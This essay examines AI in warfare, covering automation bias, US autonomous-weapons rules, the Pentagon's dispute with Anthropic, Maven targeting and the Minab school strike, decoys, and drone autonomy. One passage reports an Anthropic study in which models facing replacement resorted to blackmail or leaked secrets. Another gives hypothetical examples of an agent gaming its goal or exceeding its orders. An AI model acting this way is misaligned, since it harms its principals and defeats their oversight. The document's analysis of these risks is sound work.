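Human review works only if people notice the machine's mistakes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for those without the aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

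A more reliable machine can make human supervision worse. In an experiment published in 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to watch for failures in an automated system while doing other tasks. People caught 82 per cent of the failures when the system's reliability varied, but only 33 per cent when it stayed constant. They did much better when they had no other tasks. An army might therefore gain more by giving reviewers fewer duties than by telling them to be careful.

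Pfaff (2026), of the US Army War College, applies the same concern to military headquarters in *From Reliability to Fit*. The paper draws on work by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. People may also lose the skills they need to check its work.

Experiments on students may not predict officers' behaviour well. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training could not prevent it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, asking them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little about it were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among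 those who knew more. These results give some reason to think that education about AI can help, although the participants were civilians answering a survey.

Brennan concludes from the Iran war that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. This is difficult when they are working fast, and Pfaff argues that predictions make it harder. A reviewer can, at least in principle, check whether a picture shows a tank, but cannot check a prediction of what an enemy general will do tomorrow. Even the result may not show whether the recommendation was sound, since a sensible plan can fail and a poor one can succeed. Pfaff would therefore judge people and machines together, by how well they revise their understanding as events unfold.

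### Delegation as a principal-agent problem

Economists call the difficulty of getting someone else to act on one's behalf a *principal-agent problem*. The principal sets a task but can't watch everything the agent does. Armies have always had this problem with subordinates, and they manage it with training, supervision, rules of engagement and courts martial. They can't court-martial a machine, so they have to rely more on testing it and limiting what it can do.

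A machine may misread what its commander wants. An AI agent ordered to minimise losses of fuel lorries could obey by leaving them parked. A machine may fail in conditions its designers didn't foresee, as the Patriot batteries did in 2003. Or it may exceed its instructions, for example by taking another brigade's lorries because the software allows it.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere placed sixteen models in simulated companies, with access to email and a reason to act against their employers, such as a plan to replace the models. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets. Telling them not to reduced this behaviour but did not end it. The scenarios deliberately left the models few other options, and newer models have since replaced those tested, so the results show that such behaviour can occur but not how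 common it is.

A high average score can also hide unreliable behaviour. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, February 2026) tested more than a dozen models on whether agents gave consistent results, coped with small changes, failed predictably and avoided severe errors. It found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Models have improved a great deal since February, but the difference between average success and reliability still matters for a weapon. If an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time and its failures are random, it has only a 43 per cent chance of getting the same task right eight times in a row. An agent that is 99.9 per cent reliable would still make about three mistakes an hour if it took 3,000 actions in that time.

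Whether human review is worthwhile depends on how much harm the delay does. If a machine errs 2 per cent of the time and a reviewer catches half the errors, review prevents one mistake in every hundred actions. It is therefore worthwhile if a mistake does more than a hundred times as much harm as delaying one action. Delaying an attack on a bunker for review does almost no harm, because the bunker won't move. But a ship under missile attack could be lost in a two-minute delay, which is why navies have long had defensive guns that can fire automatically.

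Automation bias changes this calculation. If overworked reviewers catch only 5 per cent of errors, review prevents one mistake in a thousand actions, and removing the reviewers looks much more reasonable. Giving them fewer cases might be a better remedy.

In the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the administration also calls the Defense Department, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". That may well be right for missile defence or routine office work, but it is hard to defend as a general rule because the harm from delay varies so much between decisions.

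### US rules on delegated force

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets. A commander can satisfy its requirement for "appropriate" human judgment by deciding where, when and why to launch a weapon that then acts alone. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) concludes that the requirement for human judgment does not mean a human must be in the loop. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention", supports that conclusion.

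The directive's main restraint is its approval process. According to the Congressional Research Service, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries must approve a covered weapon before formal development. Three officials must approve it again before fielding, one of them different from the first group. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need, but the Pentagon must now tell Congress about any waiver. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. If the weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator for input.

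A weapon must also be retested if its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning. This requirement could be hard to reconcile with Hegseth's strategy, which calls for the latest AI models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release.

The directive does not cover cyber operations, unarmed vehicles, mines or any AI that is not part of a weapon. Software that ranks targets for an officer therefore seems to fall outside it, even if the officer accepts nearly every recommendation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the chain of software from sensor to strike should itself count as a weapon system. The concern seems reasonable given the evidence on automation bias, since a person who always agrees adds very little judgment.

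Outsiders also can't tell how strictly the Pentagon applies its rules. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has been largely unwilling to discuss how it has used the review process.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how the department would manage the risks if a new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, and the 2023 text is the latest version known to be public.

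Congress may write firmer rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate's draft defence bill would require human supervision, a way to stop each system and records of how it selected its targets. The bill would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check these systems, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

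### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's January strategy also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, which would prevent suppliers from forbidding uses that the law allows. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) interprets the clause as replacing a higher standard of "meaningful human control" with the ordinary legal standard for force. The article may overstate the change, because the directive requires only appropriate judgment. But the clause does cover fully autonomous weapons, since US policy doesn't prohibit them.

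The Pentagon had already made much the same demand of Anthropic. According to Anthropic's court petition, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the department began using Claude in March 2025 and that September insisted on being allowed to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

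Relations worsened after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, reportedly with help from Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and it refused. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and in March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

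The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, and that a model with built-in restrictions could fail during one. In principal-agent terms, it worries that the model's maker would control it as well as its user. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that autonomous weapons may become critical to national defence, but says today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to run them. The company worries that a model could follow its user's instructions and still kill the wrong people. It also considers the law on mass surveillance out of date.

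There is little public evidence to settle the question of reliability. As of April, the Congressional Research Service knew of no public sign that the Pentagon was using any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon. On the risk of a shutdown, Anthropic says it cannot access, alter or switch off Claude once the model is running on classified systems. The appeals court answered that the company still shapes each new version through training, and that the military can't keep using old ones. Anthropic's point does reduce the danger of a sudden shutdown during an operation, because the military could test a new version before installing it, but the 30-day target leaves little time for such tests.

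The courts have so far disagreed. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a Washington appeals court upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found no retaliation and held that the broader law covers what a supplier does to change how a product functions, whatever its motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to cover sabotage and deception, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

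Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the court had not decided as of 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. A victory for Anthropic might not help other suppliers much. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the June memorandum calls for contracts that prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, and directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy.

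## Finding targets and planning strikes

Most of the work behind an air strike is office work, which military staffs do in a set order that soldiers call the *kill chain*. Suppose an army suspects that its enemy keeps missiles in a warehouse near a port. In the first step, *collection*, a satellite photographs the warehouse, a drone films lorries arriving, and an antenna picks up a radio call. In *fusion*, analysts work out which observations concern the same lorries and building. An analyst then *nominates* the warehouse, adding it to a list of proposed targets with its coordinates, military purpose and priority. Planners choose a weapon, perhaps a bomb that can break the roof without bringing down the flats next door. A commander, usually with a lawyer's advice, approves or rejects the attack. Afterwards, in *damage assessment*, analysts compare new pictures with old ones to decide whether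 the missiles were destroyed or the aircraft must go back.

The United States does much of its target-finding and strike planning in Palantir's Maven Smart System. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, said that processes that once took hours or days now took seconds with AI, as Brennan notes for the Washington Institute. Bloomberg reported that work on the list of proposed targets took minutes with Maven, compared with hours in earlier conflicts, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

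| Step | What the software does | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Image models search video and satellite pictures for vehicles and people | No clear figure |
| Fusion | Maven brings many feeds together on one screen, and Anduril's Lattice combines sensor data | Hours or days down to seconds |
| Nomination | Maven ranks possible targets, with a language model inside it | Hours down to minutes |
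| Choice of weapon | Maven suggests weapons | No clear figure |
| Approval | A person decides | None, and a longer list leaves less time for each target |
| Damage assessment | Little public evidence of a role | No clear figure |

The reported savings come before anyone approves an attack. The last step, checking the results, gets much less attention. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, as saying that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. Without that check, a force cannot tell whether its software is making its strikes better or worse.

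### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were filming far more video than analysts could watch. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took over. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the project's two main parts, a set of image models and the Maven Smart System. The models find objects in video and pictures, and the Maven Smart System combines feeds from drones, radar and satellites with written reports in a single display. This year the deputy defence secretary told Pentagon leaders that the system would become a programme of record, which makes it a lasting part of the military's equipment.

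In unfamiliar terrain, the first image models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and sometimes less than 10 per cent, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Those figures are for models from about 2017 and are weak evidence of how accurate current models are.

Even a correct detection can lead to a bad strike. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most of the surveillance was on the compound, Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that two friends had been driving him home from work at an olive press. The attack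 killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but it couldn't identify who was inside, and the commander had very little time to find out.

Language models came later. Brennan describes Anthropic's Claude as an additional reasoning layer within Maven. Such a layer might, for instance, summarise forty reports about one warehouse or answer a typed question about which sites near a certain road stored missiles last month. US forces reportedly used Claude in the opening attack on Iran, despite Trump's order to stop using it (Angelo, 2026, *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*). The government also said in a lawsuit that it had used Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, to enable strikes on Iran, according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using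 Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026). These accounts establish that the models were used, but they don't show what the models wrote or how often that changed what an officer did.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours they struck more than 1,000 targets and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. O'Connor puts the total at 13,000 targets after one month, while Brennan, citing a Central Command fact sheet, gives more than 13,000 in 38 days.

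On either count, the pace fell sharply after the first day, to between 320 and 400 targets a day. That fits a campaign that opened with a prepared list. Iran's air bases, missile factories and naval yards don't move, and American planners had studied them for decades. The software may have helped staff finish the list quickly, but it wasn't needed to find most of the targets.

The supply of aircraft and munitions also limits how many targets a force can strike. In March 2003, fourteen years before Maven, US and allied forces flew about 1,700 sorties over Iraq in a single day and fired about 500 cruise missiles. A rich air force with enough bombs and a few months to prepare could already strike on that scale. The small amount of staff time needed for the target list in 2026 seems new, as does the speed with which a new report could change it. The best-supported example of that gain in speed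 is probably Brennan's account of threat warnings that reached cockpits in seconds.

Nobody can say how many of the 13,000 strikes depended on AI, because there is no identical campaign without it for comparison. It would help to know how many targets staff nominated after the war began, how many of those moved, and how long each took from first sighting to strike. If most were fixed sites from old files, AI mainly saved labour, but if thousands were launchers that would have driven away within the hour, it also allowed strikes that slower planning would have missed.

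By July, Cooper had told Washington that the target list was "mostly exhausted", according to Axios sources cited by O'Connor. Air Force General Curtis LeMay had made similar remarks during the Korean War, so a force can run out of targets without computers. Still, running out of targets casts some doubt on the view that a faster target list brings a faster victory. At that stage, more computing power could have helped only by finding things the sensors had missed or by showing that the war required something other than targets.

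Whether the campaign succeeded depends on whether one judges it by military damage or political results. Cooper said that the United States achieved its military objectives in less than forty days by degrading Iran's ability to project power. Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, judged in June that Trump had achieved none of the war's stated goals. As of 26 November, Khamenei's son led Iran, which was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Cooper may be right about the damage, since a country can lose many launchers and still refuse to give in.

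Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that the failure was one of strategic air power, which had disappointed again, this time with AI's help. This explanation fits the longer record better than blaming the software, because the United States also had overwhelming firepower in Korea and Vietnam. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do. The war is therefore rather strong evidence against expecting AI targeting to produce a political result by itself, though it is weak evidence against AI targeting as a tool.

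### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) lists at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Teachers had just begun sending pupils home because of the war, and many parents had half an hour or less to reach them.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded that US cruise missiles hit the school and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. As of June, the US government had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base.

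The base belongs to the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and is less than 100 yards from the school. The school was once inside the base's perimeter. A wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The school also had a website and years of online activity, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

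Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters spoke to people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, gives the fullest summary, though its headline overstates what the article reports. According to these sources, US records still listed the school site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed but logged this in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. Maven then recommended the site as a target for the first day.

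Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it didn't. Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have caught the mistake, but the Pentagon had cut the command's team from ten people to one, and no specialist reviewed the site. Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir later added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for errors that people missed.

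If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven passed on a mistake that was already in the files, and people accepted it. David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a person made the final decision. It isn't public whether Maven's AI models did anything here that an ordinary database search would not have done. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that officials planned to hold back the review until after the midterm elections. By 26 November, three weeks after the vote, they hadn't released it.

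Outdated records misled targeting staff before AI was involved. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after intelligence officers relied on old maps and databases that put the embassy somewhere else. A system like Maven increases the number of records a force can act on before anyone looks at them closely. If one record in 200 is dangerously out of date (a hypothetical figure), a list of 100 targets has about a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one such mistake, and a list of 1,000 will contain about five. Research on automation bias suggests why staff might trust such a list, and those who do will find fewer of the mistakes.

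The Pentagon might have prevented this strike by using more computation to check its targets. Image models are good at comparing a target file labeled "military facility" with a recent picture of a playground, and checking 1,000 targets this way would cost almost nothing next to the missiles. Lewis says militaries don't get features that protect civilians because they rarely ask for them.

### Early Maven strikes in Somalia

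A single case like Minab can't show whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common. Shabibi looks for a pattern in Somalia, where, according to Manson, Maven arrived at a base for US special forces in December 2017. Airwars compared its records of alleged US strikes from the two years before that date and the two years after.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
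| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths reflects the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 extra deaths reflect more strikes, and about 19 reflect more deaths per strike. Maven could have contributed to those 35 deaths even if it was accurate, because its purpose was to help find more targets faster.

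In March 2017 Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians (The Intercept, 2020). The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Both changes came before Maven, as did some of the escalation. Defense One's *US Airstrikes Soar in Somalia* (2017) reported a surge in November, a month before Maven arrived. The Soufan Center, a security research group, counted 31 publicly reported strikes in 2017 and 45 in 2018, and linked the faster pace to the new rules.

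The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is also weak. The rates of one in seven and one in five correspond to about nine of 64 strikes and about 31 of 153. Even if the risk per strike had not changed, chance would produce a gap that wide about a quarter of the time. Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, Airwars cannot compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't.

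Shabibi acknowledges these problems and says it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The article's firmest conclusion is that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This fairly answers advocates who say it did, but the same data can't show that Maven increased harm. A better test would compare Somalia with a country where the rules loosened at the same time but Maven arrived later, or would use strike-by-strike records, which the Pentagon has.

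### Faster plans

Besides a target list, a campaign plan has to settle what the campaign is for, which forces should go where, and what to do if the enemy reacts. American joint staffs divide this work into seven steps. After starting the planning process, they carry out *mission analysis* to work out what their orders require, what they know and what limits they face. They then write several alternative plans, called *courses of action*, test them in war games, and compare them. The commander chooses one, and the staff turn it into orders.

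Thunderforge is the Pentagon's best-known attempt to speed this up. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale AI to lead the project, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners (Breaking Defense, 2025). The prototype combines Anduril's data-sharing system with language models from Microsoft and Scale AI. Indo-Pacific Command, which would run a war with China, planned to use the work in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, where headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. According to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, one of the command's directors said it had never used such tools in the exercise before.

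According to the vendor, staff completed mission analysis, one of the seven planning steps, 36 per cent faster with Thunderforge. If mission analysis takes 12 hours of a 72-hour planning process, cutting it by 36 per cent saves a little over four hours, or 6 per cent of the total. That would be useful, but it is far from producing plans in seconds. A convincing test would give the same orders to several staffs, let only some of them use the software, and have officers grade the results without knowing which staffs had used it.

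U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Joint Warfighter Experiment 2025* (2025) makes a similar claim without giving a number. It says that AI tools sped up the writing of courses of action during a week of simulated operations with allies in November 2025. Lockheed Martin hosted the simulation.

In a 2025 US Air Force experiment, people took about 16 minutes to write three courses of action, while software produced ten in about eight seconds. The general who described the results said that not all of the software's plans were workable. If each plan took five minutes to check, checking all ten would take 50 minutes, longer than people took to write their three. In a later trial, the Air Force reported that 97 per cent of the best software's solutions were workable, compared with 48 per cent for people, who needed about 19 minutes. The comparison somewhat favours the software because it sets the best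 software against people in general, but the improvement is large and addresses the main complaint about the earlier trial.

These trials suit software well because the problems have clear limits. The planner knows which aircraft are available, how far they can fly and where the targets are. An evaluator can mark a plan wrong if it sends a fighter beyond its fuel range, but can't score the sort of judgment that mattered most in 2026, such as whether Iran's government would give in.

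### Hiding from the machines

All of this assumes the force knows where the targets are. Burdette and colleagues' January 2026 report for RAND gives reasons to doubt that AI will reveal everything on a battlefield, as does *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), a book on AI and nuclear war by RAND researcher Edward Geist. These researchers argue that combining data from many sensors is a hard computing problem, that deception is cheap, and that processing cannot supply information nobody collected.

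The computing problem comes from fusion, which means combining data from several sensors. If a drone and a satellite each see ten lorries on the same roads, there are 3.6 million ways to match the drone's lorries to the satellite's. If a radar also sees ten, there are about 13 trillion ways to match all three sets. Standard methods quickly find the best match for two sensors, but with three or more the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently.

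This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a staff doesn't need the perfect match and approximate methods usually find a good one in a reasonable time. The more serious difficulty is that several matches may fit the data almost equally well. A faster computer will find the best fit sooner, but that fit may still be wrong. An enemy can make this more likely by putting identical lorries on the road.

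The point about missing information is firmer. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can never increase the information they contain about their source. A better model can extract more from a blurred picture, and most military pictures probably have a lot left to extract. But if a launcher was in a tunnel when the satellite passed, the picture contains nothing about it beyond what an analyst might guess from the road outside.

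Deception exploits the detector's mistakes. Suppose 50 missile launchers are hidden in a region with 20,000 ordinary lorries. An image model flags 90 per cent of the launchers it sees and, by mistake, 1 per cent of the lorries. The defender then adds 500 decoys, and the model takes 80 per cent of them for launchers. The share of alarms that are real is

*S* = *Rd* / (*Rd* + *Lf* + *Dg*)

where *R*, *L* and *D* are the numbers of real launchers, lorries and decoys, and *d*, *f* and *g* are the shares of each that the model flags. The figures are invented, and the table shows how *S* changes.

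| Situation | Real launchers flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 45 | 200 | 18% |
| 500 decoys | 45 | 600 | 7% |
| 500 decoys, and a model that mistakes a tenth as many lorries | 45 | 420 | 10% |
| 500 decoys, and a second kind of sensor | 41 | 60 | 40% |
| 500 decoys, and a third kind of sensor as well | 36 | 6 | 86% |
| 500 decoys that usually fool the second sensor too | 41 | 340 | 11% |

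Even without decoys, fewer than one alarm in five is real, because lorries are much more common than launchers. With decoys, a force that fired at every alarm would use 645 missiles to hit 45 launchers. If a decoy costs $20,000 and a missile costs $2 million, $10 million worth of decoys would draw $800 million worth of missiles. In practice, the force would check alarms before firing, but this would give the real launchers time to fire or leave.

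Making the image model ten times better at recognising lorries barely helps, because by then most of the false alarms are decoys. A different kind of evidence helps more. In the fourth and fifth rows, each extra sensor passes 90 per cent of the real launchers but only 10 per cent of the lorries and decoys that the earlier sensors flagged. It might detect engine heat or the radar reflection of several tonnes of steel. Two extra sensors raise the share of alarms that are real from 7 per cent to 86 per cent, but nine more launchers are missed.

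This is the best reply to Burdette and Geist, and the trend in sensors supports it. Satellites and drones have become cheaper and more numerous, and software can now analyse far more of what they record than people ever could, and over longer periods. A week of images may expose a decoy that looks perfect in one photograph by showing that nobody refuels it and no tyre tracks lead to it.

The reply depends on the sensors making unrelated mistakes, which a careful defender will try to prevent. In the last row, the defender has fitted the decoys with heaters and metal reflectors, so the second sensor passes 80 per cent of them and adds very little. AI could also help the defender by scheduling the movements of hundreds of decoys, sending out matching radio traffic and keeping the false picture consistent across sensors, which used to require a large and disciplined staff. But one overlooked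 detail can expose a whole class of decoys, and the defender may not know which sensors the enemy has.

So far, forces that hide small, mobile weapons have had the advantage over those trying to find them. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft carried out about 1,500 strikes on targets linked to Iraq's Scud missiles, but the Air Force could not confirm in its own postwar survey that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Sensors have improved enormously since then, yet analysts cited by the Turkish outlet Harici made a similar point about Iran in 2026, saying that its crews can launch drones from the back of a truck and that tracking every Iranian vehicle is virtually impossible.

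A fast kill chain should matter most when a hidden weapon has to come out to fire. Suppose a missile crew needs 30 minutes to leave a tunnel, launch and return. A drone that passes overhead every two hours will spot a quarter of these outings, while one that passes every 20 minutes will spot them all, at least ten minutes before the crew is back in the tunnel. An attacker that needs 40 minutes from sighting to impact will still miss every time. If AI cuts that delay to ten minutes, the attacker can hit every launcher it recognises, unless the defender also sends out decoys.

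## Autonomous weapons in large numbers

In Ukraine, commanders often attack tanks and missile launchers with small drones. Tactical drones, which have ranges in the low tens of kilometres, account for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian systems, according to an estimate by the British research institute RUSI cited in *Engines of war*. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera.

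Every FPV drone in flight takes up a pilot and a radio link. A brigade with 1,000 drones and 40 pilots can fly 40 at a time, or fewer if their video signals interfere. *Edge compute*, processing carried on the drone itself, can loosen both limits. A chip that steers the last kilometre lets the drone finish its attack without the pilot or the link. If the drone could also navigate and choose its own target, it wouldn't need a pilot, and the brigade could fly as many drones at once as it could launch.

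### Jamming and the last kilometre

A jammer cuts a drone's radio link by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. The link is weakest near the target because the enemy keeps jammers there and because a descending drone loses its line of sight to the pilot's antenna.

Scharre (2024), in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, describes very high losses from jamming on both sides and a Ukrainian remedy called the "autonomous last mile solution". At a test range in Ukraine, Scharre watched a pilot lock a drone onto a target and let go of the controls, after which the drone flew into the target. The software tracked a patch of pixels without sophisticated machine learning, and its developer was "essentially a guy in his garage".

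According to the newsletter Trench Art, Ukraine began using AI targeting on a large scale in 2025 on first-person-view (FPV) drones and in 2026 on longer-range, fixed-wing drones. A pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters about hitting what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. As relayed in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, Mex said there was "absolutely no way" the drone would have reached it without the extra guidance.

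Both sides also avoid jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. The cable carries the video and commands, so there is no radio link to jam. But it can snag, and its spool adds weight. Each drone also still needs its own pilot, so fibre doesn't increase the number of drones a brigade can fly at once.

### What fits on a drone

An FPV drone's battery has to power its motors as well as any chip. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, considers adding an Nvidia H100, the data-centre chip used in the Omaha calculation. The chip and a spare battery would add about 1.5 kilograms, and Davis estimates that the drone could power the chip for only about ten seconds. That estimate looks far too low, since a 100-watt-hour battery could run a 700-watt chip for more than eight minutes if the motors drew nothing. Cost is a more serious obstacle,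 because an FPV costs roughly $500 while an H100 sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and an attack drone destroys its chip when it explodes.

Drone makers use small vision models. A model with a few million parameters can pick out vehicles in video on a chip that draws about ten watts. The Ukrainian ZIR module, described in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, is about the size of a bar of soap and fits several kinds of drone. Another module, the TFL-1, reportedly costs about $50. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs about 50 gigabytes of fast memory even when compressed, so a first-person-view (FPV) drone can't carry the sort of model that drafts a campaign plan.

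Small models are enough for the final approach because the chip only has to track one target for a short time. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers a kilometre in 40 seconds. A March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, summarised in Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, says this guidance works over the last 100 to 1,000 metres. *Engines of war* puts the range at two kilometres or more, depending on conditions. Onboard software can also help a drone navigate without GPS, for instance by comparing the ground below with a stored map.

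Choosing the right target is much harder. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator to identify targets, and that developers had to adapt the models to new or complex surroundings. Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones could not yet hit moving lorries. AI still could not fully replace the operator by September 2026, according to UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026). Field hardware also slows improvement because engineers have to adapt each new model to chips and power supplies unlike those in a data centre, as Dotterrer pointed out for the Modern War Institute.

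### Lanchester's square law

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations that relate the sizes of two forces to the result of a fight between them. Suppose side A has *A* aircraft, each of which destroys *α* enemy aircraft an hour, and side B has *B* aircraft, each of which destroys *β*. Each side then loses aircraft at a rate proportional to the number of opponents shooting at it.

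d*A*/d*t* = −*βB*

d*B*/d*t* = −*αA*

Multiplying the first equation by *αA* and the second by *βB* makes both right-hand sides −*αβAB*. The left-hand sides, *αA* × d*A*/d*t* and *βB* × d*B*/d*t*, are then equal, so *αA*² − *βB*² stays constant throughout the fight. If this difference starts above zero, side A still has aircraft when side B has none. A force's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of the number of aircraft it has.

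A force that doubles in size fires twice as many shots and spreads the enemy's shots over twice as many aircraft. An army outnumbered two to one therefore needs units four times as effective to fight to a draw (*Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts*, 2008).

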